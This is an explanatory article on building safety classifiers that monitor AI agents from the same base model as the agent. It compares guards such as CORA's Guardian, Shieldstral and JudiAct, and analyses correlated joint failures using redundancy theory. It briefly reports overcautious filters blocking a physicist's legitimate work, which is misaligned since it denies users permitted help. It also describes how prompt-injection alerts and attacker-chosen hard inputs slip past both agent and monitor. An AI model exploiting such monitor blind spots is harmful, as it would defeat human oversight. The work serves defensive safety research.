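# Building a safety classifier and a policy model from the same open-weight multimodal model

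## What it means for a policy model and a safety classifier to share a base

Many AI systems contain a policy model and a safety classifier. The policy model reasons about a task and chooses an answer or an action. The safety classifier, also called a guard model, judges whether an input, an output or an action is safe. Developers often make both by further training copies of one published model, called the base model, on data for each job. The two models may therefore share weaknesses.

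*CORA* (Feng, Du et al., 2026) describes a system of this kind for smartphones. The policy model, AutoGLM-Phone-9B, receives a screenshot and a user's request, such as booking the cheapest daytime flight from Paris to Malmö. It outputs one small action at a time, such as tapping at given coordinates, typing some text or swiping. Before the phone carries out the action, a second model, the Guardian, receives the request, the screenshot, the recent steps and the proposed action as a line of text. It estimates the risk of taking that action on that screen as a number between 0 and 1. If the number is low enough, the phone carries out the action. Otherwise a third model, the Diagnostician, writes a short explanation and chooses whether to abort, ask the user to confirm, or send the agent back to reconsider.

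The Guardian and the Diagnostician both started as AutoGLM-Phone-9B-Multilingual, a sibling of the agent, AutoGLM-Phone-9B. The agent's model card lists GLM-4.1V-9B-Base, a general-purpose model for images and text, as its base. The card for mlx-community's *AutoGLM-Phone-9B-Multilingual-4bit*, a compressed conversion of the sibling, lists the same base. The agent, the Guardian and the Diagnostician therefore all descend from the same published parameters. Feng and colleagues used 1,588 training examples to turn the sibling into the Guardian.

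### Inside an open-weight vision-language model

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) defines open-weight models as those whose weights are publicly available to download. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, train it further or switch off the filters around it, and the original developer cannot reliably recall the copies.

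A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. It usually has three parts. The vision encoder cuts the image into small patches and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each. A connector reshapes these vectors to fit the language model. In Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), the connector is a two-layer network that compresses each two-by-two block of neighbouring patches into one vector. The language model then receives the image vectors in the same sequence as the words of the request and produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *A failure of Imagination* (2026), which summarises the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, explains that the image vectors enter the context just as the vector for any other token does.

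Developers rarely build all three parts from scratch. The Qwen team started Qwen3-VL's encoder from SigLIP-2's public checkpoints (saved sets of weights) and kept training it. According to *Counting Circuits* (2026), the older LLaVA-1.5 connects an encoder from another family, CLIP, to a large language model.

This layout matters for safety because the language model has no access to the pixels. If the encoder produces the same vectors for a greyed-out button and an active one, the language model can't distinguish the buttons from those vectors. Some systems reduce this problem by also providing a text description of the screen. For instance, CORA can use the phone's own list of on-screen elements where one exists, which may include the correct label for a misread icon.

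### What fine-tuning, adapters and probes change

Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on data for a particular job. Full fine-tuning can change every parameter, so it produces a complete new set of weights, the same size as the original. *ANCHOR* (2026), for example, describes fully fine-tuning three VLMs, including GLM-4.1V-9B-Base, into agents that operate a computer through its screen.

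An adapter is a small set of added parameters that a developer trains while the base model's own parameters stay fixed. The common form is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. Take one weight matrix W in the network, which turns a vector x into Wx. LoRA leaves W alone and adds a correction, so that the layer computes

Wx + BAx,

where A squeezes x down to r numbers and B expands those back to full width. Only A and B learn. Feng and colleagues used r = 16. For scale, the layers of the mid-sized Qwen3.5-9B are 4,096 numbers wide, according to *Ovis-Embedding* (2026). A square matrix of that width has about 16.8 million entries, while A and B together have 131,072, less than one per cent. Take the adapter away and the original model is back, unchanged.

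A probe is smaller still. It is a classifier trained on another model's internal activations, the vectors that the model's layers compute on the way to an output. The simplest probe takes the activation h at one layer and computes σ(w·h + b), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If h has 4,096 entries, the probe has 4,097 trained parameters. The probe doesn't change the model, so it can only use information that the model already computes.

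### Choosing an action and judging one

*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes the policy model's job in terms of control. The model selects actions (a tool call, a database write, a robot command), and each action changes the state of the environment. *Fara-7B* (2025) presents one such model, which takes in screenshots of a web browser, writes out some reasoning, and then outputs a command with the coordinates of the click. For its successor, *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5 at three sizes, from 4 to 27 billion parameters, on demonstrations from a stronger model. They also trained it to get the user's approval before an irreversible step such as a payment. A policy model may therefore already have some safety training before anyone attaches a classifier.

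The classifier has a narrower job, because the agent has already proposed the action. The guard in *OSGuard* (2026) receives the user's instruction, the state of the screen and one candidate action, and returns one of three verdicts: allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. If the guard refuses the action, the agent gets a short explanation and proposes something else. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) instead grades web actions by consequence. Typing a review is SAFE, adding an item to a cart is LOW, and posting the review in public is HIGH. The user chooses the level at which the agent must stop and wait. In content moderation, the classifier judges text, pictures or sound rather than actions. The guard in *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes a user's prompt and another model's response and labels each as harmful or not.

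A VLM produces text, though, and a safety check needs a verdict. There are three usual ways to get one.

The simplest way to get a classification from the model is to have it write the label. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL to output only the risk level, while Zhu and colleagues' model writes out its reasoning before the label. Either way, the developer gets a one-word label that doesn't show how close the decision was.

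A second method reads the model's probabilities. Before it emits a token, a language model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The developer asks "Is this action unsafe?", takes the logits z for "yes" and "no" at the point where the answer would begin, and computes

score = e^z(yes) / (e^z(yes) + e^z(no)) = σ(z(yes) − z(no)).

The output is now graded, and it needs no new parameters.

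The third method replaces the vocabulary with a small trained layer, called a classification head. Feng and colleagues take the Guardian's activation h at the last token and compute σ(w·h + b). They use the last token because these models process a sequence from left to right, so only the activation at the final position can reflect the whole input. In training, an error on a harmful step counted three times as much as an error on a safe one, because letting harm through is the worse mistake.

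The second and third methods both compute a score of the form w·h, where h is the last activation. In a standard language model, each logit is a weighted sum of the entries of h, so z(yes) − z(no) is too. The model acquired those weights while learning to produce text, whereas a head learns its own w from examples of harm. Both scores depend on the information in h, and most of the network that computes h comes from the base model.

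A score still needs a threshold. Feng and colleagues set theirs with a procedure called conformal risk control. The user names a budget α for the share of steps that are both harmful and executed. The developer takes n labelled steps held out from training and picks the highest threshold for which

(number of harmful steps that would pass + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

With 1,000 such steps and a budget of one per cent, at most nine harmful ones may pass.

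### Four degrees of sharing

"Sharing a base" covers quite different arrangements. The closest form of sharing uses one set of weights with two prompts. Feng and colleagues built a version of this as a comparison for CORA, prompting AutoGLM to review its earlier reasoning for safety in a sentence or two and then state the next action. The actor and the checker are the same network, so any difference between them has to come from the prompt's wording and contents.

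A looser arrangement keeps the policy model's network frozen and trains a small addition to judge safety. The addition may be a probe that reads activations the network already computes when choosing an action, which adds almost no computation. Or it may be an adapter that the system switches on for a separate pass over the screenshot and the proposed action. The adapter can depart further from the policy model than the probe can, because it changes the network's computation instead of only reading it. CORA's Guardian comes close to this arrangement, with an adapter and a head on a frozen network, but that network is the agent's sibling.

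In the next arrangement, the two models are separate fine-tunes of one checkpoint. Their weights start out identical and diverge as one model is trained to complete tasks and the other to recognise harm. One of the agents in *ANCHOR* is a full fine-tune of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and Zheng and colleagues fully fine-tuned the same model as a guard for web agents. A developer who downloaded an agent from one project and a guard from the other could end up with a shared base without planning to.

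Finally, the two models may share only a component or a teacher. VLMs from different companies can both contain an encoder initialized from SigLIP-2. A teacher is a larger model whose outputs serve as training data. Zhu and colleagues used a large Qwen model to write the reasoning about text, images and video that their guard learned to imitate, although the safety labels came from existing datasets. If such a guard checks a policy model that learned from the same teacher, the two may have picked up the same habits of judgement even if they share no weights.

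Some pairs barely fit even this loosest category. In *MobileGrail*, Zhang, Li and Chen (2026) fine-tuned a guard from Qwen3.5-2B and used it to check an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B. The two models belong to the same family but differ in generation, size and checkpoint. The guard also learned to judge from a teacher model outside the family, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

These arrangements are ordered by how much the models have in common, but their errors don't necessarily overlap in the same order. A single network given two prompts with different information might make less similar errors than two copies fine-tuned lightly on similar data.

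### How much a second model adds

Zhang and colleagues call their guard independent, and it does run separately from the agent, without access to the agent's prompt or internal reasoning. Statistical independence is a stronger property, which would require the guard to be no more likely to err on inputs where the agent errs than on other inputs. Separate weights don't guarantee this, and the more the two models' errors overlap, the less protection the guard adds.

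Suppose that, during the flight booking, a fake system alert appears with an urgent instruction to open a link to recover an endangered account. The agent treats the alert as an instruction to follow and proposes to tap the link. The Guardian has some advantages in catching this error. It receives the user's request in a separate, fixed field, it has to assess only one tap, and Feng and colleagues designed it to treat all on-screen text as untrusted evidence. But its encoder and most of its knowledge of what alerts look like come from the same base as the agent's. If the agent went wrong because the base model represents this alert as genuine, the Guardian may well give the tap a low risk score.

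The guard's accuracy on a test set may differ from its accuracy on the agent's own actions. Zheng and colleagues reason that a guard with 95 per cent recall, meaning it catches 95 per cent of risky actions, would let one in 20 through. That holds if the risky actions an agent attempts resemble the ones in the test set. But their examples came from human annotators who explored websites and recorded what each button did, so the set was not a sample of agents' mistakes. More than one in 20 will get past the guard if its misses cluster on the pages that also mislead the agent, and fewer will if its misses fall elsewhere.

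The failure that matters most is a joint one, in which the policy model errs and the safety classifier misjudges the same input. CORA's calibration measures joint failures, because a step counts against the budget only when the proposed action is harmful and the Guardian's score lets it pass. Its guarantee therefore doesn't assume that the two models fail independently, but it does assume that future steps resemble the calibration steps. If an attacker invents a new kind of pop-up after calibration, that assumption no longer holds, and the budget gives little indication of how often both models will fail on it.

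## Released systems and the reasons developers give

Feng and colleagues built CORA's guard themselves from a model closely related to the agent. Many operators will instead download a finished classifier, and several of those classifiers were built from open-weight models that other teams turn into assistants and agents.

Mistral AI released Shieldstral, a classifier for text and images, on 4 August 2026 (*Introducing Shieldstral*). It is built on Ministral-3B-Base-2512, a small general-purpose Mistral model that processes images through the Pixtral encoder (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, *Shieldstral*, 2026). OpenAI took the same approach for text alone, fine-tuning its two gpt-oss-safeguard models from the gpt-oss models of the same sizes (*Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, 2025). SingGuard-NSFA screens for threats to agents,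 such as prompt injection and tool abuse, and all four of its sizes are based on Alibaba's Qwen3.5, according to Help Net Security (*SingGuard-NSFA*).

Three older guards also started from open-weight multimodal models. Meta made Llama Guard 4 by pruning Llama 4 Scout (removing parts of the trained network to make it smaller) and then fine-tuning the result. Google built ShieldGemma 2, which judges only images, on Gemma 3. GuardReasoner-VL, an academic guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a label, is based on Qwen2.5-VL.

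| Classifier | Base | Parameters (billions) | What it judges | Licence | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shieldstral | Ministral-3B-Base-2512 | 3 | text, images | Apache 2.0 | 2026 |
| SingGuard-NSFA | Qwen3.5 | 0.8, 2, 4, 9 | requests to agents and their responses | open source | 2026 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | gpt-oss | 20, 120 | text | Apache 2.0 | 2025 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 4 Scout, pruned | 12 | text, images | Llama 4 Community License | 2025 |
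| ShieldGemma 2 | Gemma 3 | 4 | images | Gemma Terms of Use | 2025 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | 3, 7 | text, images | open weights | 2025 |

Mistral, OpenAI, Meta and Google each built their safety classifiers from their own models. A customer who uses both an assistant and a safety classifier from one of these companies may therefore, by default, get two models built from the same base.

### Shieldstral's questions and scores

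An operator sends Shieldstral an instruction that sets the context and strictness, a yes/no question, and the content to judge. The question might be "Does this content promote physical violence?" or "Is this image safe to show to a minor?" The score comes from the model's logits for "yes" and "no", the second method described earlier. In its tests, Mistral counted any score above 0.5 as a yes. The operator can enforce a different rule by changing the question, without changing the model's parameters.

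Calvi and colleagues chose a yes/no question format partly because public safety datasets sort harm into incompatible categories, and a yes/no question can express any of them. This gave them about 54.1 million training examples: 45.2 million from public text datasets, 4.4 million that another language model helped to write, and 4.5 million with images. The number of separately labelled items is smaller, because the same item can appear with several questions. For example, one violent message can appear with "Is this message unsafe?" (yes), "Does this content promote violence?" (yes) and a question about a harm it doesn't contain (no). The team also added reworded copies of the "yes" examples, because the method produces too many "no" examples.

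The synthetic examples train the classifier to make finer distinctions. A language model rewrote harmless texts so that each broke one rule but not a neighbouring one. One rewritten text encourages someone to set a building on fire while people sleep inside, so the right answer is "yes" to a question about physical violence and "no" to one about the neighbouring category. Harmful pictures are harder to produce this way, so the team added ordinary photographs as safe examples and instead varied the questions, using about 2,000 phrasings. Roughly 30 per cent of those were inverted, as in "Is this image safe from violence?"

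Calvi and colleagues fine-tuned lightly, training LoRA adapters on the language model, and found that full fine-tuning was no better overall. They then blended the weights of a checkpoint trained on all the data (0.6), a checkpoint trained on public data alone (0.3), and Ministral-3B-Instruct (0.1). Ministral-3B-Instruct is Mistral's general assistant, so Shieldstral contains a small share of a model that a developer might well use as the policy model. This makes Shieldstral slightly closer to the assistant than it would be if the two were separate fine-tunes of one base.

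Mistral reports results as F1 scores, which combine two quantities. Precision, P, is the share of flagged items that really break the rule. Recall, R, is the share of rule-breaking items that the classifier flags. Then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

On unfamiliar rules, the checkpoint trained only on public data had a precision of 90.8 per cent but a recall of 46.0 per cent, for an F1 of 61.1. A low F1 can therefore come from a guard that is usually right when it flags content but misses more than half of what it should catch.

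Shieldstral averaged 84.9 on text. The Decoder reports in *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models* that the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard also averaged 84.9, while Qwen3Guard-8B averaged 84.0, Nemotron-3.5-Safety 83.3 and Llama Guard 4 69.1. On images, Shieldstral averaged 83.8, OmniGuard 77.6 and LlavaGuard 71.6. Mistral ran all of these tests and chose which models to compare with its own.

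Mistral's claim to the best result on images holds only against the guards it tested, which did not include the GuardReasoner models. On five image benchmarks, including the three that Mistral used, Zhu and colleagues report averages of 76.1 for the larger GuardReasoner-VL and 92.4 for the larger version of their own GuardReasoner-Omni. The 92.4 can't be compared directly with Mistral's average of 83.8, because the two cover different sets of benchmarks and Zhu and colleagues drew some of their training data from the same collections as the tests.

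A test by a competing team is more persuasive. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard called JudiAct and compares it with several others on three public benchmarks. Shieldstral came first among the guards that accept every type of input involved, with a mean F1 of 76.1 against JudiAct's 74.6. Llama Guard 4 scored 58.7. GuardReasoner-Omni scored 67.7, below GuardReasoner-VL at 70.9. This reverses the order in Zhu and colleagues' tests, so rankings from a guard's own developers evidently don't always hold in other tests.

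### What a guard inherits from its base

The main technical reason for starting from a VLM is that it already interprets images and language. The most direct test of this advantage would train two guards on the same labels, one from a VLM and one from scratch. The evidence here is less direct, but JudiAct comes fairly close to isolating what the base model contributes.

He and colleagues built the guard JudiAct from Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct. They froze the image encoder and the language model, and trained only a LoRA adapter in the language model's attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the input. They then tested whether the guard could recognise risks that arise from the picture and the request together, such as when a user asks the way to the elevator while the picture shows flames and smoke. The unmodified model's F1 on these judgements was 6.0 per cent, and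 JudiAct's was 52.7 per cent. The adapter can't add anything to the image encoder's vectors, so they must already have contained much of the information that JudiAct needed.

JudiAct receives exactly the same image vectors as Qwen3-VL-4B, so any visual information the encoder loses is unavailable to both models.

Strengths and weaknesses in particular languages also carry over. OpenAI tested gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard on exam questions professionally translated into 14 languages. At the highest reasoning setting, the 120-billion-parameter models averaged 81.3 and 80.9 per cent respectively. They scored 83.0 and 83.5 in German, and 62.4 and 60.2 in Yoruba, the weakest language for both. OpenAI cautions that this test measures performance in a chat rather than classification. Yoruba is probably hard for other companies' models too, since developers have far less Yoruba text to train on.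 Still, an operator who uses gpt-oss-safeguard to check a gpt-oss assistant should expect the classifier to be weaker in some of the languages where the assistant is weaker.

Base models differ in how well they can judge safety before they are fine-tuned as classifiers. Ministral-3B-Base, which had no safety training, never flagged a violation when Calvi and colleagues asked it Shieldstral's questions about unfamiliar rules. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss-20b as an assistant, and it scored an F1 of 78.7 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set before it was fine-tuned into a safeguard model and 82.9 afterwards. OpenAI's safeguard model probably owes more of its judgement to its base model than Shieldstral does, although the two tests differ too much for an exact comparison.

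Starting from a trained model should also reduce the need for labelled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends the company's models to developers who lack enough samples to train a good classifier for each risk. Training sets for the guards vary widely in size. CORA's 1,588 examples covered one narrow task on phones. He and colleagues used 20,126 main examples and another 59,748 with labels from existing datasets. *ProGuard* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used about 87,000 for text and images, and Zhu and colleagues used 181,000 across text, images, video and sound.

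A base model lets a team start with few labels, but a team that can collect many may do better by using them. OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard working from written rules, and it suggests a dedicated classifier for more complex risks.

### Serving, speed and local control

If the guard is an adapter on the policy model's own base, an operator can keep one copy of the base in memory and switch the adapter on for safety checks. A model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. A second full copy would take another 8, while an adapter takes a small fraction of that. JudiAct's design allows this sharing, but Shieldstral's doesn't directly, because blending the three checkpoints produced a complete set of weights. An operator who runs a Ministral assistant and adds Shieldstral has to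 load a second model of 3 billion parameters.

A shared base can still simplify the software around the models. gpt-oss-safeguard was trained on the same prompt format as gpt-oss and works with OpenAI's existing interface for developers, so a team that already serves gpt-oss has little new to set up. These sources contain no measurements of this benefit.

A guard's speed depends mostly on how it gives its verdict. SingGuard-NSFA has a slow mode, which writes out an analysis, and a fast mode, which passes the vector at the last token to several small classification heads at once. According to Help Net Security, the fast mode takes 45 to 57 milliseconds per item. JudiAct, which writes three short notes about the case before it decides, took a median of 4.47 seconds in tests by He and colleagues. The GuardReasoner-VL model with 3 billion parameters took 5.77 seconds, longer than the 4.92 seconds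 for the 7-billion-parameter version. The inputs and probably the hardware differ between the two reports, but those differences alone can't explain a gap of around 80 times.

The fast mode does not require the guard to share a base with the policy model, because a small classifier from any family can produce a score in one pass. OpenAI's reasoning guards are slow, so for Safety Reasoner, the internal equivalent of these guards, the company uses smaller classifiers to select the content worth checking. It sometimes runs the slower check while the user is already receiving an answer.

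Local control is a reason to choose open weights, but it also doesn't determine which model family to use. Shieldstral runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, under a licence that permits modification. An operator can therefore keep private images on its own machines and decide how strict to be. The Decoder reports problems for users who lack that control. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's filters for its Claude Fable 5 model sent 8 to 9 per cent of tasks to a weaker model. A medical physicist who couldn't adjust the filters himself called the model unusable because his work so often includes the word "nuclear".

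Business Standard reports in *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* that OpenAI offers its classifier for images of child sexual abuse free to vetted organisations, but only through an API, a connection to a model on OpenAI's computers. In early internal tests, the classifier cut the number of images that people had to review by 48 per cent while finding about as many abusive ones as the existing system. The organisations get risk scores rather than the model's weights, so unless OpenAI tells them which model the classifier was built from, they have no direct way to find out whether it shares a base with any other model they use.

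### Rules that change without retraining

Developers can write a rule in plain language and give it to gpt-oss-safeguard along with the content to classify. OpenAI's examples include a games forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to find fake reviews. If the rule turns out to be too loose, the developer edits the text. With an ordinary classifier, the same change would usually require new labels and another round of training.

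This flexibility depends on the base model, because applying a new rule is a form of following instructions. Calvi and colleagues found some evidence for this link when they blended Mistral's assistant into their classifier with a weight of 0.1. On unfamiliar rules, blending raised F1 from 61.1 to 65.3 for the checkpoint trained on public data, but by only 0.2 points for the checkpoint also trained on the synthetic examples. Training on the synthetic examples had a much larger effect, raising F1 from 61.1 to 84.4.

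Shieldstral's developers tested the finished model on a separate list of 52 narrow categories, none of which matched a training category one to one. They used different language models to write the test cases. Shieldstral scored 91.3, Nemotron-3.5-Safety 91.8 and the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard 94.1. These are high scores, but each test case involved only one question, and language models wrote both the harmful texts and the near misses.

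OpenAI's stricter internal test gave the classifier several sets of rules at once and counted an answer as correct only if every label was right. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model was correct on 46.3 per cent of inputs and its base model on 32.5 per cent. Even Safety Reasoner reached only 52.2 per cent. An operator who supplies several sets of rules at once should therefore expect at least one wrong label on about half of inputs.

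SingGuard-NSFA's developers freeze the model and train a new head for each new kind of risk, so adding a rule requires some labeled examples but no change to the underlying network. Such heads also work on other guard models. Adding them to Llama Guard 3 raised its F1 by 17.6 points on the project's own multilingual test. This gain suggests Llama Guard 3 was already computing useful information that its normal output didn't show.

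### Pairings that nobody chose

Unrelated teams have built an assistant and a content-moderation guard from the same base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which one of *ANCHOR*'s agents and the guard in *WebGuard* also share. Yu and colleagues, mostly at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, trained the guard, ProGuard. In *OOD-MMSafe*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), from Fudan University, Ant Group and other institutions, fine-tuned the base model to answer users' questions more safely. An operator looking for a careful assistant and a strong guard could reasonably pick one from each team.

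Building a guard from the same model as the system it protects is consistent with how guards are usually described. Yu and colleagues present guards as separate, modular components and define the model under protection as any system that generates text or images. This is accurate as far as compatibility goes, since ProGuard can process a Qwen model's output as easily as any other model's. But it doesn't establish whether ProGuard is equally good at catching a Qwen model's mistakes.

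Newer models offer the same opportunity. Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-4B, the model from which He and colleagues made JudiAct. SingGuard-NSFA and the browser agent Fara-1.5 each include a version made from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model. An operator who wants to guard a Fara agent against prompt injection might choose SingGuard-NSFA because it specialises in agents, without noticing their common origin.

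An operator can't infer which of the base model's weaknesses survive training just from knowing that the two models share it. Wen and colleagues wrote 455 test cases in which an innocent question becomes dangerous in the scene shown. The unmodified Qwen2.5-VL-7B failed to recognise the danger in 82.6 per cent of them, partly because the researchers kept cases that leading models got wrong. After they trained the model, its failure rate fell to 7.3 per cent.

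Suppose ProGuard kept the base model's original weakness. If an operator paired it with the unmodified model as the assistant, both would miss many of the same dangers. If the operator used Wen and colleagues' version as the assistant instead, ProGuard would still miss those dangers, but the assistant would handle most of them safely, so the two would fail together less often. Both pairs share a base model, and the difference comes from what each team did to it afterwards, which the operator can't learn from the base model's name.

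### A guard tested on its own base

None of the scores so far measure how often a guard and a policy model fail on the same input. Mistral and OpenAI tested their classifiers on labelled text and images, not on inputs that had already misled a particular assistant.

He et al. come closest to measuring joint failures of the guard and the assistant. They used Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct as the assistant and placed various guards before or after it, including JudiAct, which was fine-tuned from the same model, and the unmodified model prompted to act as a guard. When the guard checks finished answers, a successful attack is very nearly a joint failure, in which the assistant writes a harmful answer and the guard misses it. The exceptions are attacks that succeed because the guard's verdict triggers a rewrite that is itself harmful.

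The table below shows the share of attacks that succeeded in that arrangement. MM-SafetyBench combines harmful requests with pictures, and HarmBench is a standard set of harmful requests. The figures in brackets, calculated from He and colleagues' results, are the approximate share of the assistant's harmful answers that got past the guard.

| Guard behind Qwen3-VL-4B | Guard's base | MM-SafetyBench | HarmBench |
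|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.8% | 14.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, unmodified | the assistant itself | 39.9% (98%) | 10.3% (73%) |
| JudiAct | Qwen3-VL-4B | 29.6% (73%) | 0.9% (7%) |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 7 billion | Qwen2.5-VL | 39.1% (96%) | 2.8% (20%) |
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 4 Scout | 38.3% (94%) | 4.4% (31%) |
| Shieldstral | Ministral-3B | 39.0% (96%) | 1.9% (13%) |

The unmodified model let through 98 per cent of its own harmful answers on MM-SafetyBench. Shieldstral and Llama Guard 4, from unrelated families, let through 96 and 94 per cent of the same answers. These answers were evidently hard for most guards, whatever their base, so the 98 per cent figure is not strong evidence that a model can't catch its own mistakes. On HarmBench the trained guards did far better than the unmodified model, and JudiAct did best of those in the table even though it has the same base as the assistant.

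In this comparison, safety training seems to matter more than a separate base. But the comparison doesn't show that sharing a base is harmless, because JudiAct differs from the other guards in its training data and the verdicts it can give, as well as in its base. For instance, it can ask for a safe revision, while most of the others can only allow or refuse. To isolate the effect of the base, He and colleagues would have had to give the same training to a second model of similar ability from another family.

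The scoring could also miss the joint failures that a shared base makes most likely. HarmBench has its own classifier for judging answers, but for the other benchmarks He and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger model from the same family as the assistant and JudiAct. If models in that family tend to miss some kind of harm, the assistant may produce it, JudiAct may pass it and the judge may mark the answer as safe.

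## What the theory of redundant systems predicts

The test by He and colleagues measured how often each guard and the assistant failed together. That rate can be high because the guard is inaccurate in general, or because it tends to fail on the same inputs as the assistant. Engineers who build software for aircraft, railways and nuclear reactors have studied this difference since the 1980s, and their mathematics applies to any pair of components.

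### The joint failure rate of two components

For an input drawn at random from those that reach the system, let A be 1 if the policy model errs and 0 otherwise, and let B be 1 if the classifier misjudges the same input and 0 otherwise. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that A and B equal 1. The product AB is 1 only when both components fail, so the joint failure rate is the average of AB, which by the definition of covariance equals p₁p₂ + Cov(A, B).

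The correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the standard deviations of A and B. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). The joint failure rate is therefore

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies this formula to the safeguards that developers put around language models. The formula is exact if A and B describe the same inputs, so separate tests of the policy model and the classifier don't measure ρ.

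B also needs a careful definition, because a classifier can err by passing something harmful or by blocking something harmless. A classifier that blocks a tenth of harmless actions but never passes a harmful one has a high error rate but no joint failures. The examples below therefore count only inputs that contain a danger, such as a harmful request or a fake alert. On these inputs, the policy model errs by going along with the danger, and the classifier errs by failing to flag it.

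Suppose the policy model errs on 5 per cent of these inputs and the classifier misjudges 10 per cent. Out of 10,000 inputs, the policy model fails on 500. If the failures are independent, the classifier misses a tenth of those, which leaves 50 joint failures, or 0.5 per cent. If the failures have a correlation ρ of 0.3, the joint failure rate is 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.0654 = 0.0246, or about 2.5 per cent. The classifier still stops about half of the policy model's errors, so it's worth having, but it does only as well as an independent classifier that misses about 49 per cent of all dangerous inputs.

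A correlation of 0.3 is larger than it may sound because, as Alotaibi and Ahmed point out, ρ can't reach 1 when the two failure rates differ. If the policy model fails 5 per cent of the time and the classifier 10 per cent, the maximum is 0.69, which means the classifier misses all of the policy model's errors.

The next table gives the joint failure rate for three classifiers, with the policy model's error rate still at 5 per cent.

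| Classifier's error rate | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.10% | 0.41% | 1.02% |
| 10% | 0.50% | 1.15% | 2.46% |
| 25% | 1.25% | 2.19% | 4.08% |

A strong classifier from the same base can therefore allow fewer joint failures than a weak one from another base. A same-base classifier with an error rate of 2 per cent and a correlation of 0.3 allows fewer than an independent classifier with an error rate of 25 per cent. The independent classifier does better only if its error rate is below about 20 per cent. A classifier from another family probably won't be fully independent either, and at a correlation of 0.1 it would need an error rate below about 8 per cent to do better than the same-base classifier.

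An operator can choose between two guards by comparing the share of this particular policy model's errors that each guard misses. That share reflects both the guard's accuracy and how much its errors overlap with the policy model's, so the operator doesn't need to know ρ separately. The bracketed figures from He and colleagues' test are rough estimates of this share.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

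N-version programming is a method for making critical software more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions at once and uses the majority answer. Its advocates expected separate teams to make unrelated mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why the versions may fail together even if the teams never communicate.

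Their explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. Imagine everyone who might have written the program. For an input x, let θ(x) be the share of those people whose version would fail on x. This is the input's difficulty, which Eckhardt and Lee call its intensity. Now pick two of the programmers at random. On that one input their versions fail independently, so both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives a joint failure rate of

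E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The probability that both systems fail on the same input is the square of the average failure rate plus the variance of input difficulty. Assuming independence leaves out the variance, which is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose each version fails with probability 0.01 on 90 per cent of inputs and 0.41 on the other 10 per cent. Each then fails on 5 per cent of inputs on average. If their failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.25 per cent of inputs. The true rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.41² = 0.0169, or about 1.7 per cent, and almost all of it comes from the hard inputs. In the first formula this corresponds to a ρ of 0.30, although the two versions have no code or authors in common.

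The effect also occurs with reliable components. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that fail on an average of two in every 10,000 inputs, where about 99 per cent of inputs cause no failures in any version. If the versions failed independently, a vote among five would cut the failure rate by a factor of more than 100,000. When inputs vary in difficulty, the same vote cuts it by a factor of about 100. Getting below one failure in a billion then takes 17 versions, instead of the five that would be enough if failures were independent.

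The joint failure rate also depends on which inputs arrive, and an attacker can choose them. If an attacker sends only the hard inputs from the example above, the rate rises from 1.7 per cent to about 17 per cent (0.41²). A researcher who measured ρ on those inputs alone would get zero, because they are all equally hard, and would be badly misled about the risk of joint failure. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how versions fail together.

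### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the independence assumption by having 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. Each program read simulated radar points, checked 15 mostly geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with one another, and accepted a program once it had passed 200 random tests. They used a different 200 for each program so that the tests wouldn't filter out faults common to several programs.

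Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program. Six programs never failed, and even the worst was correct on 99 per cent of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 inputs, a figure derived from the paper's test statistic (z = 100.51).

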